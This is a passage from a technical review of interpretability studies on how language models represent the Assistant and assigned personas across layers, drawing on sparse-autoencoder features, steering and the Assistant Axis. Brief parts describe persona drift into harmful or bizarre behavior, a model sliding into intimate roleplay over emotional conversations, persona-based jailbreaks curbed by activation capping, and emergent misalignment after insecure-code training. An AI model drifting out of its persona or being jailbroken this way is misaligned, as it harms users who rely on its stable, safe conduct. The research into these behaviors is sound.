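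Those layers are at relative depths of 61% and 67%, much deeper than layer 9 in Gemma-3-4B-IT, which is at 26%. Kharlapenko and colleagues searched for connected features only from layer 10 onwards, partly because they thought earlier layers mostly processed individual tokens, so they couldn't have found a task feature a quarter of the way in. But steering with whole task representations also worked best in the middle layers. Both results could be right, since inferring a rule from examples may take more layers than reading an instruction such as "write a story". Even so, there is no general reason to expect task features at a quarter of a model's depth.

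### From a broad identity to a product name

The A-summon features are four of the 15 Assistant-inducing features in the study. The other 11 change what a speaker claims to be or how it behaves.

| Effect on other speakers | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant steps in | 3274, 14298, 17452, 25147 | none | none |
| Identity | 1697: an overeager Assistant; 2575: being an AI or language model; 11963: the same, mixed with whom "I" and "you" refer to | 220: AI-like self-descriptions | 794: being Gemma, a language model developed by Google |
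| Habits | 3733: asking whether it can help | 143: comforting the user; 738: mentioning a request; 972: asking for questions; 2439: saying it is here to help | 1417: mentioning that it has a task |

The identity features at layer 9 change a persona substantially. At layer 17, most of the features change the persona's habits but not its identity. When feature 972 is amplified, Lyra is still an archivist, but she keeps asking whether the visitor has any questions. By layer 22, the identity feature represents one particular product. Amplifying feature 794 turns Lyra into an assistant in a library that spans "three vast models", and steering against it makes it harder for Gemma to give its own name.

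Danilov and colleagues see a progression from a coherent Assistant identity to behavioral traits and then to narrow facts. The features fit that description, but only seven of them come from the two deeper layers. In addition, the Assistant's habit of asking whether it can help, found at layer 9, is as narrow as any habit at layer 17.

The identity features are also hard to classify as either operations or content. The study counts feature 794 as both an Assistant-inducing feature and a Concept feature, because being Gemma is a subject as well as an identity. Feature 2575 at layer 9 concerns much the same subject more broadly. If it had been found at layer 22, a labeller might well have counted it as a Concept feature too.

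The researchers found no feature that gives another speaker the Assistant's manner of talking and changes nothing else. They conclude that the Assistant's style comes from the absence of a different mode. That may be part of the answer, but the Assistant's manner may also be spread over several features, such as the Tone features labelled "formal", "humble" and "casual" at layer 22. Across the Assistant and the four personas, each of these features has between 94% and 100% of its activation in the Assistant.

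### Immersive Simulation Mode

The researchers found the mode by suppressing Narrative features, which should only make text plainer. For six of the 27 Narrative features at layer 9, three of 35 at layer 17 and two of 30 at layer 22, suppression also brought back the Assistant, either as a commentator or in the way the characters spoke. Conversely, a negative push on two Assistant-inducing features at each of layers 9 and 17 made the text more literary. No other pair of classes was linked in this way, and no random direction showed the pattern.

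Two of the six layer 9 features, 4360 and 133, distinguish the settings unusually well. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each feature fires on at least one token. In the last row, Gemma continues the opening of a story without being asked for a story.

| Setting | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Janitor | 100% | 100% |
| Teacher | 98.3% | 45.0% |
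| Robot | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Dog | 96.7% | 100% |
| Story on request | 100% | 100% |
| Story continued | 20.5% | 100% |

The researchers treat two features as parts of Immersive Simulation Mode, a state in which the model writes as a character instead of as an Assistant describing one. Feature 4360, which they call a "launch gate", fires on only 1% to 3% of tokens, mainly at the newline just before the reply. Feature 133, their "speech carrier", stays active over continuous stretches of character speech, which make up 21% to 43% of tokens. The mode can vary in degree, and other features may contribute to it.

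In the unsteered reply, Lyra smooths her moss-green velvet robe and introduces herself as Lyra Silversong, a name whispered among the older trees. When the researchers steer against feature 133, the reply is only "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here" and a short welcome. She keeps her name and job, but the theatrical narration is gone. With a story request, the same steering makes Gemma say "Okay, here's a short story" before telling the story.

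The result of amplifying feature 133 fits the account less well. Lyra stops saying "I", and the reply becomes third-person prose about a woman who runs her fingers over a silver-decorated book and catalogues scrolls. If the feature made the model inhabit the role more deeply, Lyra should speak more fully as herself. Feature 133 may instead promote the language of fiction in general, including speech in character.

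The published examples for feature 4360 show weaker effects than the name "launch gate" suggests. When the feature is pushed down, Lyra still greets a traveler and describes millennia of watching civilizations rise and fall. When it is amplified, the Assistant introduces itself much as before. Only the story changes clearly, gaining an Assistant-style preamble when the feature is pushed down. Feature 4360 is a good indicator that a role or requested story is about to begin, but there is less evidence that it causes this. The strongest reported effect comes from pushing against both features together.

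### When the Assistant slips into the mode

Feature 133 also fires in 4.3% of the Assistant samples, none of which contains a request for a role or a story. It fires most often when the user expresses stress (23%) or anger (16.2%). Disgust, helplessness, fear, anxiety and relief also raise its firing rate, and playful messages trigger it about 6% of the time regardless of their target. On average, it fires more often when the emotion concerns the user (2.6%) or is aimed at the model (1.7%) than when it concerns a third party (0.8%). Those three figures average 1.7%, well below the overall 4.3%, so the researchers may have counted them differently.

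In one example, a user calls Gemma a "wise digital oracle" and asks it to settle an argument about a shared drive. Gemma replies with a stage direction in which it adjusts its "digital spectacles" and hums. When the researchers push against feature 133, Gemma offers to help and asks what the disagreement is about.

The published example for stress is much less theatrical. A user is overwhelmed by choosing a yoga mat, and without steering, Gemma invites them to take a deep breath "with me". The steered reply also tells the user to breathe, then helps with the mat. So steering can have a very mild effect even for stress, the emotion with the highest density. Feature 133 is also weaker in the Assistant setting, where its peak activation averages 68 when it fires, compared with 202 to 341 in the persona and story settings. These figures show a less clean switch than the word "mode" implies.

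*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes emotional instability in Gemma. Danilov and colleagues hypothesize that the mode amplifies it, but they did not test this.

They looked for the same mode in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 7, 15 and 23 of 32. The clearest match was feature 101460 at layer 15, which fires as the model's turn begins. Its density is 0% for the Assistant, at least 99.8% for every persona, 100% for stories on request and 85.8% for continued stories. It separates the Assistant from the other speakers more cleanly than either Gemma feature. Pushing against the feature makes Lyra introduce herself as "an expert in information management" instead of talking about hallowed halls.

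No single message in the dataset triggered the feature in Llama's default Assistant, so the researchers tried longer conversations in a small pilot. They chose 12 emotional and 12 neutral opening messages, and another language model played the user for 10 turns.

In conversations with emotional openings, Gemma's feature 133 was active from the first reply and averaged 72% of its usual level for personas. Llama's feature started at zero, reached the persona level by the fourth turn and stayed there. After a neutral opening, both features stayed almost inactive. One Llama conversation began with a user who felt helpless about tiling a kitchen. By the tenth turn, Llama's replies described holding the user close and guiding their hand on the putty knife.

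The pilot does not show how often this would happen with ordinary users. The researchers picked the 12 emotional messages because they activated feature 133 in Gemma, so Gemma's immediate response was almost guaranteed. Llama's drift is more informative, since those messages did not activate its feature at first. But the simulated user had instructions to stay in the same emotional state, avoid any resolution and, if anything, "deepen the immersion", so Llama may simply have joined a scene the user kept building. Giving the simulated user the same distress but no immersive language would test whether distress alone causes the drift.

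### Measuring the distance from Assistant to persona

Examples of steered text provide limited evidence, so the researchers also measured what steering does inside the network. They built an axis between the Assistant and the personas, following *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026).

They started with 40 neutral prompts that would suit either kind of speaker. Gemma answered each one twice, once as the Assistant and once as one of the four personas. At every layer l, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the reply and then over the prompts, and took the difference:

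dₗ = mean hₗ (persona) − mean hₗ (Assistant)

Scaled to length 1, this difference of means is the axis. It points from the Assistant towards the personas.

Next they steered Gemma on 40 other prompts that each assigned a persona. They pushed each feature up and down by a quarter or half of the average peak activation among the surviving features at its layer. This is much weaker than the steering used to classify the features, so it is closer to the model's normal range. At each later layer they measured how far the stream had moved along the axis. The separation S is the shift from the upward push minus the shift from the downward push.

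Part of that separation can come from geometry. If a feature's direction already points partly along the axis, adding it moves the stream that way even when the later layers do nothing further. To estimate this passive part, the researchers repeated the measurement with 40 randomly chosen SAE features. At each layer they fitted a line that predicts S from the cosine between a feature's direction and the axis. (The cosine is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.) Anything beyond the prediction counts as the active part:

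z = (S − predicted S) / σ

where σ is the typical distance of the random features from the line. Suppose that a feature has a separation of 11, that the line predicts 5 and that σ is 3. Then z is (11 − 5) / 3 = 2, so the feature separates the two sides by two standard deviations more than its geometry would predict.

The researchers measured the 11 Narrative features whose suppression brings back the Assistant. Amplifying them moved the stream towards the personas, and suppressing them moved it towards the Assistant. For each feature, z was between 1.0 and 3.7 at the layer of greatest separation.

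The evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others. If the random features follow a bell curve, about one in six would reach a z of 1.0, but a z of 3.7 would be very rare. Choosing the best layer for each feature also raises its score. The study reports p-values below one in a million at most layers, but these measure how consistent the excess shift is across the 40 prompts, and a random feature could also have a consistent excess.

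Narrative features that do not bring back the Assistant would be a useful additional control, since Narrative features also tend to be active for personas and stories. If they moved the stream just as far, the axis would mostly reflect literary style.

The Assistant-inducing features that make text more literary when suppressed should move the stream the other way. Feature 2439 did so clearly, with a z of −3.4 at layer 32, and feature 3733 did so only in the final layers. Feature 3274's results were hard to interpret because they did not scale with the strength of the push. Feature 220, which gives personas AI-like self-descriptions, moved the stream towards the personas, with a z of 2.6, which the researchers attribute to its overlap with one of the Narrative features. So not all features that bring in the Assistant lie at the Assistant's end of the axis.

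For five of the six features injected at layer 9, the separation generally grew until layer 20, where the average z was 2.1, then fell and rose again towards the end. The sixth feature, 2368, had the opposite effect until layer 21. The z for features injected at layer 17 held steady at about 2.8, and features injected at layer 22 had weaker effects.

Layer 20 is 59% of the way through the network. Because z compares each feature with random ones at the same layer, larger activations in deeper layers can't by themselves explain the peak. The layers after 9 seem to build on the push, so a layer 9 feature that affects who speaks does not fully determine the speaker at that layer.

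The researchers also suggest that the mode is related to persona drift, in which models slip into harmful or bizarre behavior unlike their usual persona. *The Assistant Axis* reports that movement along its axis predicts such drift. The Llama pilot makes the connection plausible, but the researchers did not measure the original axis during the pilot's conversations.

### How well the word "operational" fits

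The best numerical evidence for the word is the number of features that switch between the Assistant's voice and that of a character or narrator. Adding the A-summon features to the Narrative features whose suppression brings back the Assistant gives 10 at layer 9, 3 at layer 17 and 2 at layer 22. Layer 9 has the most even though it has the fewest surviving features overall. This count falls much more sharply than the combined total of Narrative and Assistant-inducing features, but even at layer 9 these features make up less than a tenth of the 108 survivors.

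Six of those 10 features are Narrative, so they also change style. Feature 133 seems to follow style at least as closely as it follows the speaker. It fires in every sample for the janitor and the dog but in only 45% of samples for the teacher, who is just as much an assigned persona. Danilov and colleagues attribute the gap to the teacher's style being similar to the Assistant's. If that is right, the feature's activity depends partly on how unlike the Assistant a character sounds, and the feature could reasonably be called an early Tone feature.

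The mode's clearest features also sit at different relative depths in the two models, at 26% in Gemma and 47% (layer 15) in Llama. The researchers examined Llama's layer 7, at 22%, but found the clearest feature at layer 15. They believe the mode emerges before layer 15. This would be easy to check, because the set of SAEs they used includes layer 11, at 34%, which they did not analyse.

They do not claim that the features are necessary or sufficient for immersive writing. In their own data, Gemma continues most stories without feature 4360 and usually plays the teacher without feature 133. Llama repeated safety refusals in three of the 12 emotional conversations although its feature was active.

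Ablation would be the natural test of whether the model relies on these features. In a preliminary check, removing a single feature rarely changed the behavior the researchers had tied to it. They attribute this to redundancy, since several features may carry the same information and the model may recover it from other tokens. This is a good reason to remove features in groups.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, just under halfway through the model. They looked for features that support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word or applying an invented rule, and called them "pointer-like". In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt attached to certain words. Removing nine pointer-like features for this task together cut accuracy on questions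 the model had previously answered correctly from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at about 94% on average. The same experiment on the A-summon features, or on the six Narrative features at layer 9, would show whether Gemma-3-4B-IT depends on them.

At the same layer, Hoang and colleagues found thousands of "value-like" features connected with facts about cities, none of which were among the pointer-like features. They chose the two groups by different methods, so we can't tell from the numbers which kind is more common. But the layer clearly contains both operational and content features, so finding operational features at a layer isn't enough to call the whole layer operational.

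Their results also suggest that the Gemma-3 study may have missed some operational features. Removing a pointer-like feature usually changed the scores of different next words in different contexts, as expected of a feature that copies whatever the prompt supplies. The 10-of-12 rule favours features with a consistent effect. A judge can recognise a broad change, such as the Assistant stepping in, even when the exact words differ, but more context-dependent operations could fail the test at any depth. Layers 17 and 22 may therefore contain more of them than the counts show.

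## How personas separate from the Assistant with depth

If early layers help to choose a speaker, the speakers should become easier to tell apart deeper in the network. Danilov and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma-3-4B-IT. At layer 9, 24 of the 108 surviving features are present for the Assistant and all four personas, compared with 9 of 196 at layer 22. Other studies also find that personas differ more in deeper layers, but they place the separation anywhere from about a third of the way through a model to its last few layers.

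### When a feature counts as present

Many features fire at least occasionally for several speakers, so the comparison needs a rule for deciding who "has" a feature. The researchers start with the feature's mean activation in each setting, averaged over all samples, and convert it into a share:

share in a setting = mean activation in that setting / sum of the mean activations in all settings

A feature counts as present in a setting if its share there is at least half of its largest share.

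Suppose a feature has a mean activation of 30 for the Assistant, 18 in Roleplay and 2 in Story. The sum is 50, so the shares are 60%, 36% and 4%. Half of the largest share is 30%, and only Story falls below it. The feature therefore counts as present for the Assistant and in Roleplay but absent from Story, even though it sometimes fires there.

A feature counted as absent for a persona is often only weaker. Feature 143 at layer 17, which makes the model comfort the user, has a share of 29.5% for the Assistant, 25.0% for the teacher, 16.8% for the janitor, 15.3% for the robot and 13.4% for the dog. It counts as absent for the dog because 13.4% is less than half of 29.5%, although it fires in 99.5% of the dog's samples.

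The result also depends on how the researchers group the speakers. For example, a feature might have a mean activation of 40 for the dog, 6 for the Assistant and zero for the other personas. If the researchers compare individual speakers, only the dog has the feature. If they compare settings, the Roleplay mean is 40/4 = 10, and the Assistant's 6 is more than half of that maximum, so the feature counts as shared.

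### What the five speakers have in common

When the rule is applied to the Assistant and the four personas, each speaker has 53–58% of the surviving features at layer 9, 35–46% at layer 17 and 26–35% at layer 22. An average feature is present for about 2.8 of the five speakers at layer 9 and 1.5 at layer 22. The number of features per speaker hardly changes between those two layers (roughly 57 to 63 at layer 9 and 51 to 69 at layer 22), but the speakers share fewer of them.

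All five speakers share 24, 20 and 9 features at the three layers. Chance would explain little of this overlap. If each speaker had a random 30% of the 196 features at layer 22, all five would share about 196 × 0.3⁵ = 0.5 features, compared with the nine observed.

The four personas other than the Assistant share 34, 30 and 12 features. The Assistant has 71%, 67% and 75% of these, so it doesn't separate from the personas as a group. The personas separate from one another about as much as they do from the Assistant.

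Danilov and colleagues say that the personas retain an "Assistant-associated core", but this core differs from the shared set. In their published shares, none of the 15 Assistant-inducing features meets the presence rule for all five speakers, and feature 143 comes closest with four. Their case for the core rests mainly on how often the Assistant's trait and identity features fire for the personas, even if more weakly. The trait features have an average density of 82% for the Assistant and 57% in Roleplay. Feature 2575, for being an AI or language model, fires in 47% of the dog's samples and 98.9% of the robot's.

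### What sets each persona apart

Tone and Concept features account for most of the differences between speakers. The table lists some labels for the features strongest in each speaker.

| Speaker | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | conversational, warm | mentorship, self-deprecating | Gemma as a language model, formal, humble |
| Janitor | none | hard work, gritty | customer service, comedic |
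| Teacher | warm, colloquial | teacher, friendly | praise, distinguished |
| Robot | technology | robots, analytical | heavy machinery, technical |
| Dog | dog, childlike | young child, childlike | fidgeting, childish |

Layer 9 has only seven such features, but four of them already activate mostly for a single speaker each. These are the "dog" and "technology" features, one of the two "warm" features, which has 88% of its activation in the teacher, and "childlike", which has 68% in the dog.

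The two non-human personas, the robot and the dog, account for much of the growth in subject matter. The published list appears to place each feature under the speaker where it is strongest. Of the 38 Concept features listed under speakers at layer 22, 24 belong to the robot or the dog and two belong to the teacher.

The Assistant also gains features of its own with depth. Six Tone features are strongest for the Assistant at layer 17, and 14 are at layer 22, so it is misleading to treat the Assistant as a fixed base that each persona adds to.

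A feature that is normally active for one speaker can still change another speaker's text. When the researchers steered with Tone features, 94% of those at layers 17 and 22 had a consistent effect on the Assistant. For Concept features, the figures were 92% at layer 17 and 71% at layer 22.

### Which persona is closest to the Assistant

To compare the Assistant with each persona, the researchers use a co-membership ratio:

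r = P(Assistant and X) / (P(Assistant) × P(X))

Here P(X) is the proportion of features present for persona X, and the numerator is the proportion present for both speakers. If the two sets were unrelated, the expected ratio would be 1.

Suppose a layer has 60 features. The Assistant has 20, a persona has 15, and they share 10. The numerator is 10/60 = 0.167. The denominator is (20/60) × (15/60) = 0.083. The ratio is 2, so the speakers share twice as many features as expected by chance.

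For Tone and Concept features, the teacher has the highest ratio, at 1.94 at layer 17 and 2.03 at layer 22. The lowest ratios are 0.80 for the dog at layer 17 and 0.37 for the robot at layer 22. With all surviving features included, the teacher is again highest at all three layers, and the ratios run from 0.90 to 1.22 at layer 9, from 0.89 to 1.52 at layer 17 and from 0.55 to 1.64 at layer 22.

The robot has the strongest Assistant-inducing features of any persona, even though its style and subject matter are unlike the Assistant's. This makes sense because a feature for being artificial fits a factory robot as well as it fits an AI model.

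Danilov and colleagues take the widening range of ratios as confirmation that the speakers differentiate with depth. But the ratio has more room to vary when each speaker has fewer features. If two speakers each have a proportion p of the features, their ratio can't exceed 1/p, which is about 1.8 at layer 9 and 3.3 at layer 22. A correlation coefficient adjusts for this. For two speakers with the same p, it is

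φ = (r − 1) × p / (1 − p)

At the midpoints of the published ranges for p (0.55 at layer 9 and 0.30 at layer 22), the teacher's correlation with the Assistant is about 0.27 at both layers. The lowest correlation for any persona is about −0.12 at layer 9 and −0.19 at layer 22. With these rough estimates, most of the widening disappears. The ratio is good evidence that the teacher is closest to the Assistant, but the drop in the number of speakers per feature is better evidence that personas separate with depth.

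### Why story characters look different

Characters in stories have much less in common with the Assistant than the personas do. The researchers removed features that are most active on the word "you" before comparing the three settings, because the story request doesn't address a character as "you".

| Features present in both | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and Roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
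| Roleplay and Story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and Story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The filters could have produced some of this contrast, because the test for uneven density removes features common to all three settings.

However, the filter does not bias the comparison between the first two rows, because a feature that fires for all the personas and one other setting passes whether that setting is the Assistant or Story. Roleplay still shares three to four times as many features with the Assistant as with Story.

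The trait and identity features show a clearer gap. Nine of the 11 have a published density for Story, and eight of those fire in at most 2.2% of stories. The exception, feature 2575, fires in 21%.

The Assistant's traits and identity are nearly missing from stories at all three depths. At layer 9, the three identity features have an average of about 1% of their activation in Story. The average for all Assistant-inducing features is higher at that layer, at 27%, and falls to 0% at the deeper layers. But the 27% comes almost entirely from the A-summon features, one of which fires only in stories.

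This might have more to do with the task than with the kind of speaker. The Assistant and the personas both reply to an emotional user, often to the same message, so a feature for comforting the user is relevant to both, whereas nobody in the story setting needs an answer. The researchers similarly note that the Assistant is silent in stories and has no need to express its traits. They could test this by having Gemma write stories in which a character answers the same emotional messages. If the comforting feature fires there, the difference comes from the conversation rather than from who is speaking.

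Danilov and colleagues connect the overlap to AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. If they do, one would need to know whether the Assistant and a persona are the same subject. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, suggests that stable regions in a model's space of personas could help distinguish individual minds. The Gemma results don't settle the matter, and Danilov and colleagues caution that shared features do not establish a shared subject of experience, nor do persona-specific features establish a new one.

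### The same test on Llama

The researchers repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept the personas, user messages and thresholds, had Llama write new replies, and used independently trained SAEs with 131,072 directions per layer. They used the same three layers as in their search for Immersive Simulation Mode, the deepest at a relative depth of 72%.

| | Gemma 9 | Gemma 17 | Gemma 22 | Llama 7 | Llama 15 | Llama 23 |
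|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving features | 108 | 225 | 196 | 274 | 314 | 417 |
| Shared by all four personas | 34 | 30 | 12 | 57 | 38 | 22 |
| Also present for the Assistant | 24 | 20 | 9 | 45 | 17 | 10 |
| Assistant and Story | 1 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The shared set shrinks in Llama too, from 42–57% of the features present for one speaker at layer 7 to 22–42% at layer 23. Llama's nine trait and identity features fire in 74% of Assistant samples and 56% of Roleplay samples on average, but in at most 0.1% of stories.

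Llama's Assistant separates from the personas as a group. At layer 7, it has 79% of the features common to all four personas, but at layers 15 and 23 it has only 45%. In Gemma, the Assistant's share stayed around 70%. Llama's Assistant shares 45 features with Roleplay as a whole at layer 7, 27 at layer 15 and 34 at layer 23.

The Llama replication provides less evidence about which kinds of features appear at each depth. The researchers report no counts of Narrative, Tone or Concept features for Llama, and no co-membership ratios. They also report no A-summon features, which are a large part of their case for calling Gemma's layer 9 operational. The Llama results therefore support the claim that speakers share fewer features with depth, but they don't test the proposed shift from operational features to content.

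### Where other studies place the separation

Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, searched several models for the layers where personas (sets of human characteristics, values and beliefs) differ most. They found large differences only in the final third of the layers. Even there, the activations for moral nihilism and utilitarianism overlapped, while those for conservatism and liberalism occupied more distinct regions.

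Murugan's *Persona Subgraphs* also found differences between personas in late layers. It compared eight personas in Gemma-2-2B using SAE features and attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output. Pairs of personas shared an average of 21.3% of their combined features (range 15.9% to 27.1%). Each persona had between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features, concentrated in layers 21 to 24 of the model's 26, or 81% to 92% of the way through.

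By the same measure of overlap, the ratios in the Gemma-3 study imply that the Assistant and a persona share roughly 33–50% of their combined features at layer 9 and 9–33% at layer 22. The layer 22 figures are close to Murugan's, although the two studies selected features very differently.

Both results are compatible with the Gemma-3 study, which covered layers only up to 65% depth, just short of the final third. They suggest that the separation was not yet complete at that point.

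Some differences appear in much earlier layers. *DPN-LE* (2026) compared each layer's MLP activations for opposite personality traits, such as high and low extraversion. The opposites formed separate clusters from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and the clusters became more distinct with depth. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found that neurons that respond to contrasting personality prompts were most concentrated in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

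These studies use "persona" for quite different things. A model can distinguish a dog from a factory robot with little processing, but it may only distinguish two ethical outlooks after working out what each implies for the question. The studies also measure separation differently, and the layer where two groups first become separable will usually come before the layer where they are farthest apart.

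Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, provide a different kind of evidence for the importance of the last layers. They gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 persona prompts and recorded the residual stream at the final prompt token after each of its 94 layers. At each layer, they estimated how many directions the differences between personas effectively occupy:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

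where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, PR is 10. If it all lies along one, PR is 1.

They then compared the original model with one trained on insecure code, a kind of training that can make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. At the final layer, PR was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model. Subtracting the change in a control model trained on secure code leaves a drop of about 7 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.5 points across all layers. This training therefore reduced the variety of personas most in the final layers, but the result doesn't show that personas first separate there.

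### The Assistant Axis at every layer

Lu and colleagues give the best evidence that the Assistant is distinct well before the final layers. They studied 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, answering 240 questions under each of five prompts. The researchers removed answers that did not express the role, then averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the rest to get a vector for each role.

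In all three models, the direction along which these vectors varied most had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator or consultant at the other. The default Assistant was 3% of the full range from one end. Along each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% from either end.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default Assistant's average vector and the average of all fully played roles. Lu and colleagues computed it at every layer and found that its cosine similarity with the main direction of variation was above 0.60 at all layers and above 0.71 at the middle one, so the contrast between the Assistant and other roles is important throughout these models. Cosine similarity measures only direction, so the distance between the Assistant and the other roles could still grow with depth.

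People sometimes describe the axis as a middle-layer finding, but Lu and colleagues chose the middle layer for most of their analysis. They did not find that the separation peaks there. Their search for the best place to intervene led them deeper. They tested "activation capping", which changes the residual stream h only when it moves too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, h · v is the stream's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the rule adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 6, the rule changes nothing.

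The best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, all between 70% and 89% of the way through the models. Capping these layers cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that use a role to get around a model's safety training) by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four standard tests.

### One writing point or many

The results so far suggest that personas separate from the Assistant gradually, over many layers. But Izawa and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a trait's direction turns sharply once and then stays nearly constant.

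They traced most of this effect to three attention heads in each model. In Qwen, they set the most important heads to zero in layers 20, 15 and 19, one layer after another. The model's expression of the traits fell sharply, while removing random heads had no such effect. Since the important heads are spread over three layers, "one writing point" seems to be a simplification, even in a model with a single sharp turn.

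Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct allows the most direct comparison because both groups studied it. Izawa and colleagues place the sharp turn at layer 14. Danilov and colleagues found 45 features shared by all five speakers at layer 7, 17 at layer 15 and 10 at layer 23. So 28 of the 35 features lost from the shared set disappear between layers 7 and 15, the interval that contains the turn. Danilov and colleagues' clearest feature for Immersive Simulation Mode in Llama is also at layer 15, immediately after the turn.

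This could be a coincidence. Three layers are too few to distinguish a sudden drop at layer 14 from a steady decline, and the two groups used different personas and tokens. Izawa and colleagues averaged over the whole reply, whereas most of the other study's features come from tokens just before it.

A persona can separate from the Assistant gradually even if its direction turns sharply and then stays constant. While the direction is constant, the average difference between the two conditions keeps pointing the same way, but it can still grow, and a new SAE at each layer can divide it into different features. A trait might also become detectable before its direction settles. In Qwen2.5-7B, *DPN-LE* finds separate clusters from layer 14, six layers before the sharp turn.

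Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, suggest a mechanism that would produce both patterns. They copied activations from one run of a model into another to find which components carry a persona's effect on an objective task. Early MLP layers turned the words that name the persona into a richer representation, which attention in the middle layers then used to shape the answer. The sharp turn might mark where attention brings this representation to the tokens of the reply.

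A single step probably doesn't describe the separation in every model. Izawa and colleagues found several sharp turns that depended on the trait in Gemma-3-12B, a larger relative of the Gemma model discussed here. Steering worked well at attention layers 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 of 48. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found no sharp turn, and steering was effective at layers 27, 32 and 39 of 48.

The effective layers in Gemma-3-12B lie between 38% and 58% of its depth. In the 4B model, that range would be about layers 13 to 20, where Danilov and colleagues find that Tone and Concept features become common. The two models may not process personas at the same relative depths, but a persona in Gemma seems more likely to form over several layers than at one point.

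In their capping experiments, Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects. This suggests that later layers keep pushing the model back towards the role, perhaps by attending to the persona's description again. If the model added the persona to the residual stream once and then only carried it forward, correcting the stream at one later layer should have been enough.

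Removing the three style heads from Llama and repeating the feature count would test whether those heads cause the separation. If the speakers then share far more features at layers 15 and 23, the heads cause much of it. If the count changes at layer 15 but returns to its original level by layer 23, later layers can rebuild the persona without the heads.

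## What sparse autoencoders find across depth in ordinary text

The feature counts so far come from emotional conversations, assigned personas and stories. If the kind of feature a model uses changes with depth, a similar change should appear when the model processes ordinary text.

Researchers often report that features in early layers track tokens and the form of words, while features in later layers track meaning. Danilov and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern in Gemma-3-4B-IT, where features in the early layer concerned who would speak and in what mode. Both findings can be true because most of the Gemma features come from chat markers, which have no spelling or word sense for the model to work out. Both also imply that features for subject matter should become more common with depth.

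### From word forms to meanings

Many papers assume, without testing it, the usual claim that features become more abstract in later layers. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, cite earlier work to say that early features often indicate characteristics of words, such as their first letters, and that later features are more abstract. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) treats the claim as general knowledge and uses it to justify working at layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although its authors chose that layer mainly because they knew of no public SAE for any other.

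*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) plots the strength of two features across the layers of Pythia-160M, a small research model from 2023. A feature for visual media terms is strongest in the early layers and fades with depth, while a feature for expressions of time grows and peaks in the later layers. This is direct evidence that both patterns exist, but it covers only two hand-picked features, so it doesn't show how common the patterns are.

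The rest of their study uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers. They trained one SAE for layers 3 to 11 together with a small "router", which takes the sum of the vectors from those layers as input and picks one layer for the SAE to reconstruct. They report features for units of weight and for the Olympics in shallow layers, and features for the pattern "more X than Y" and for phrases like "do everything in my power" in deeper layers.

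The router gave the most weight to the shallowest and deepest of these layers, which Shi and colleagues see as consistent with a division between low-level and high-level features. But the router is trained to reduce reconstruction error, so its weights also depend on how easily the SAE can reconstruct each layer, and they don't show on their own what kind of feature each layer contains.

These examples also show that "low-level" has no fixed meaning. The Olympics feature counts as low-level although it concerns a subject more than word form, while "more X than Y" counts as high-level although it is a grammatical pattern that can apply to any subject. Shi and colleagues define low-level features as those that settle which sense of a word applies, and high-level features as those that capture patterns over longer stretches of text. On that definition, features in deeper layers need more context,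 which is different from claiming that grammar comes before meaning.

The most recent evidence comes from *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which counts features tied to particular reasoning strategies in a larger model, Alibaba's 36-layer Qwen3-8B. These features were rare at layers 0, 3, 7 and 11 (up to 31% of the model's depth) and common at layers 23, 27, 31 and 35 (from 64%). This fits the Gemma study, where Tone and Concept features were scarce at 26% and plentiful at 50%, and it suggests that the late appearance of abstract features isn't specific to personas. However, the count covers only one kind of abstract feature, so it can't show what the early layers contain instead.

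### Board edges and changing pieces

Nobody has a list of the facts a model should be tracking in ordinary text, but such a list exists for a board game. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer called OthelloGPT on random legal games of Othello, in which players flip each other's pieces on an 8×8 board. The model receives only the sequence of moves, so any information about where the pieces are has to come from its own processing.

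Du and colleagues compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one chosen property from a layer, such as whether a tile holds an opponent's piece. The probes read the changing state of the board more accurately as depth increased.

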